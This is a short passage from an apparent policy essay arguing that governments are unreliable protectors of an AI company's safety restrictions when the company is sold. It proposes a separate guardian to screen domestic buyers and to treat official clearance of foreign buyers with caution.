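The main argument against relying on governments is that a government may itself want to misuse the model or may favour a dangerous buyer. Anthropic's two restrictions limited what the American state could do with Claude, so it would make little sense to ask the same officials to protect them. Governments also have other priorities. The American government, for example, used its golden share in U.S. Steel to save jobs. Judges defer heavily to governments that cite national security, so a bad decision may be difficult to challenge.

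It therefore seems sensible to leave foreign buyers mainly to governments, which know more about them, and have a guardian concentrate on domestic buyers that no official is likely to screen for safety. The guardian could still require official clearance before a foreign purchase, but it should not treat clearance as proof that the buyer is safe. A company from a friendly country might pass a security review and still plan to cut the safety team.
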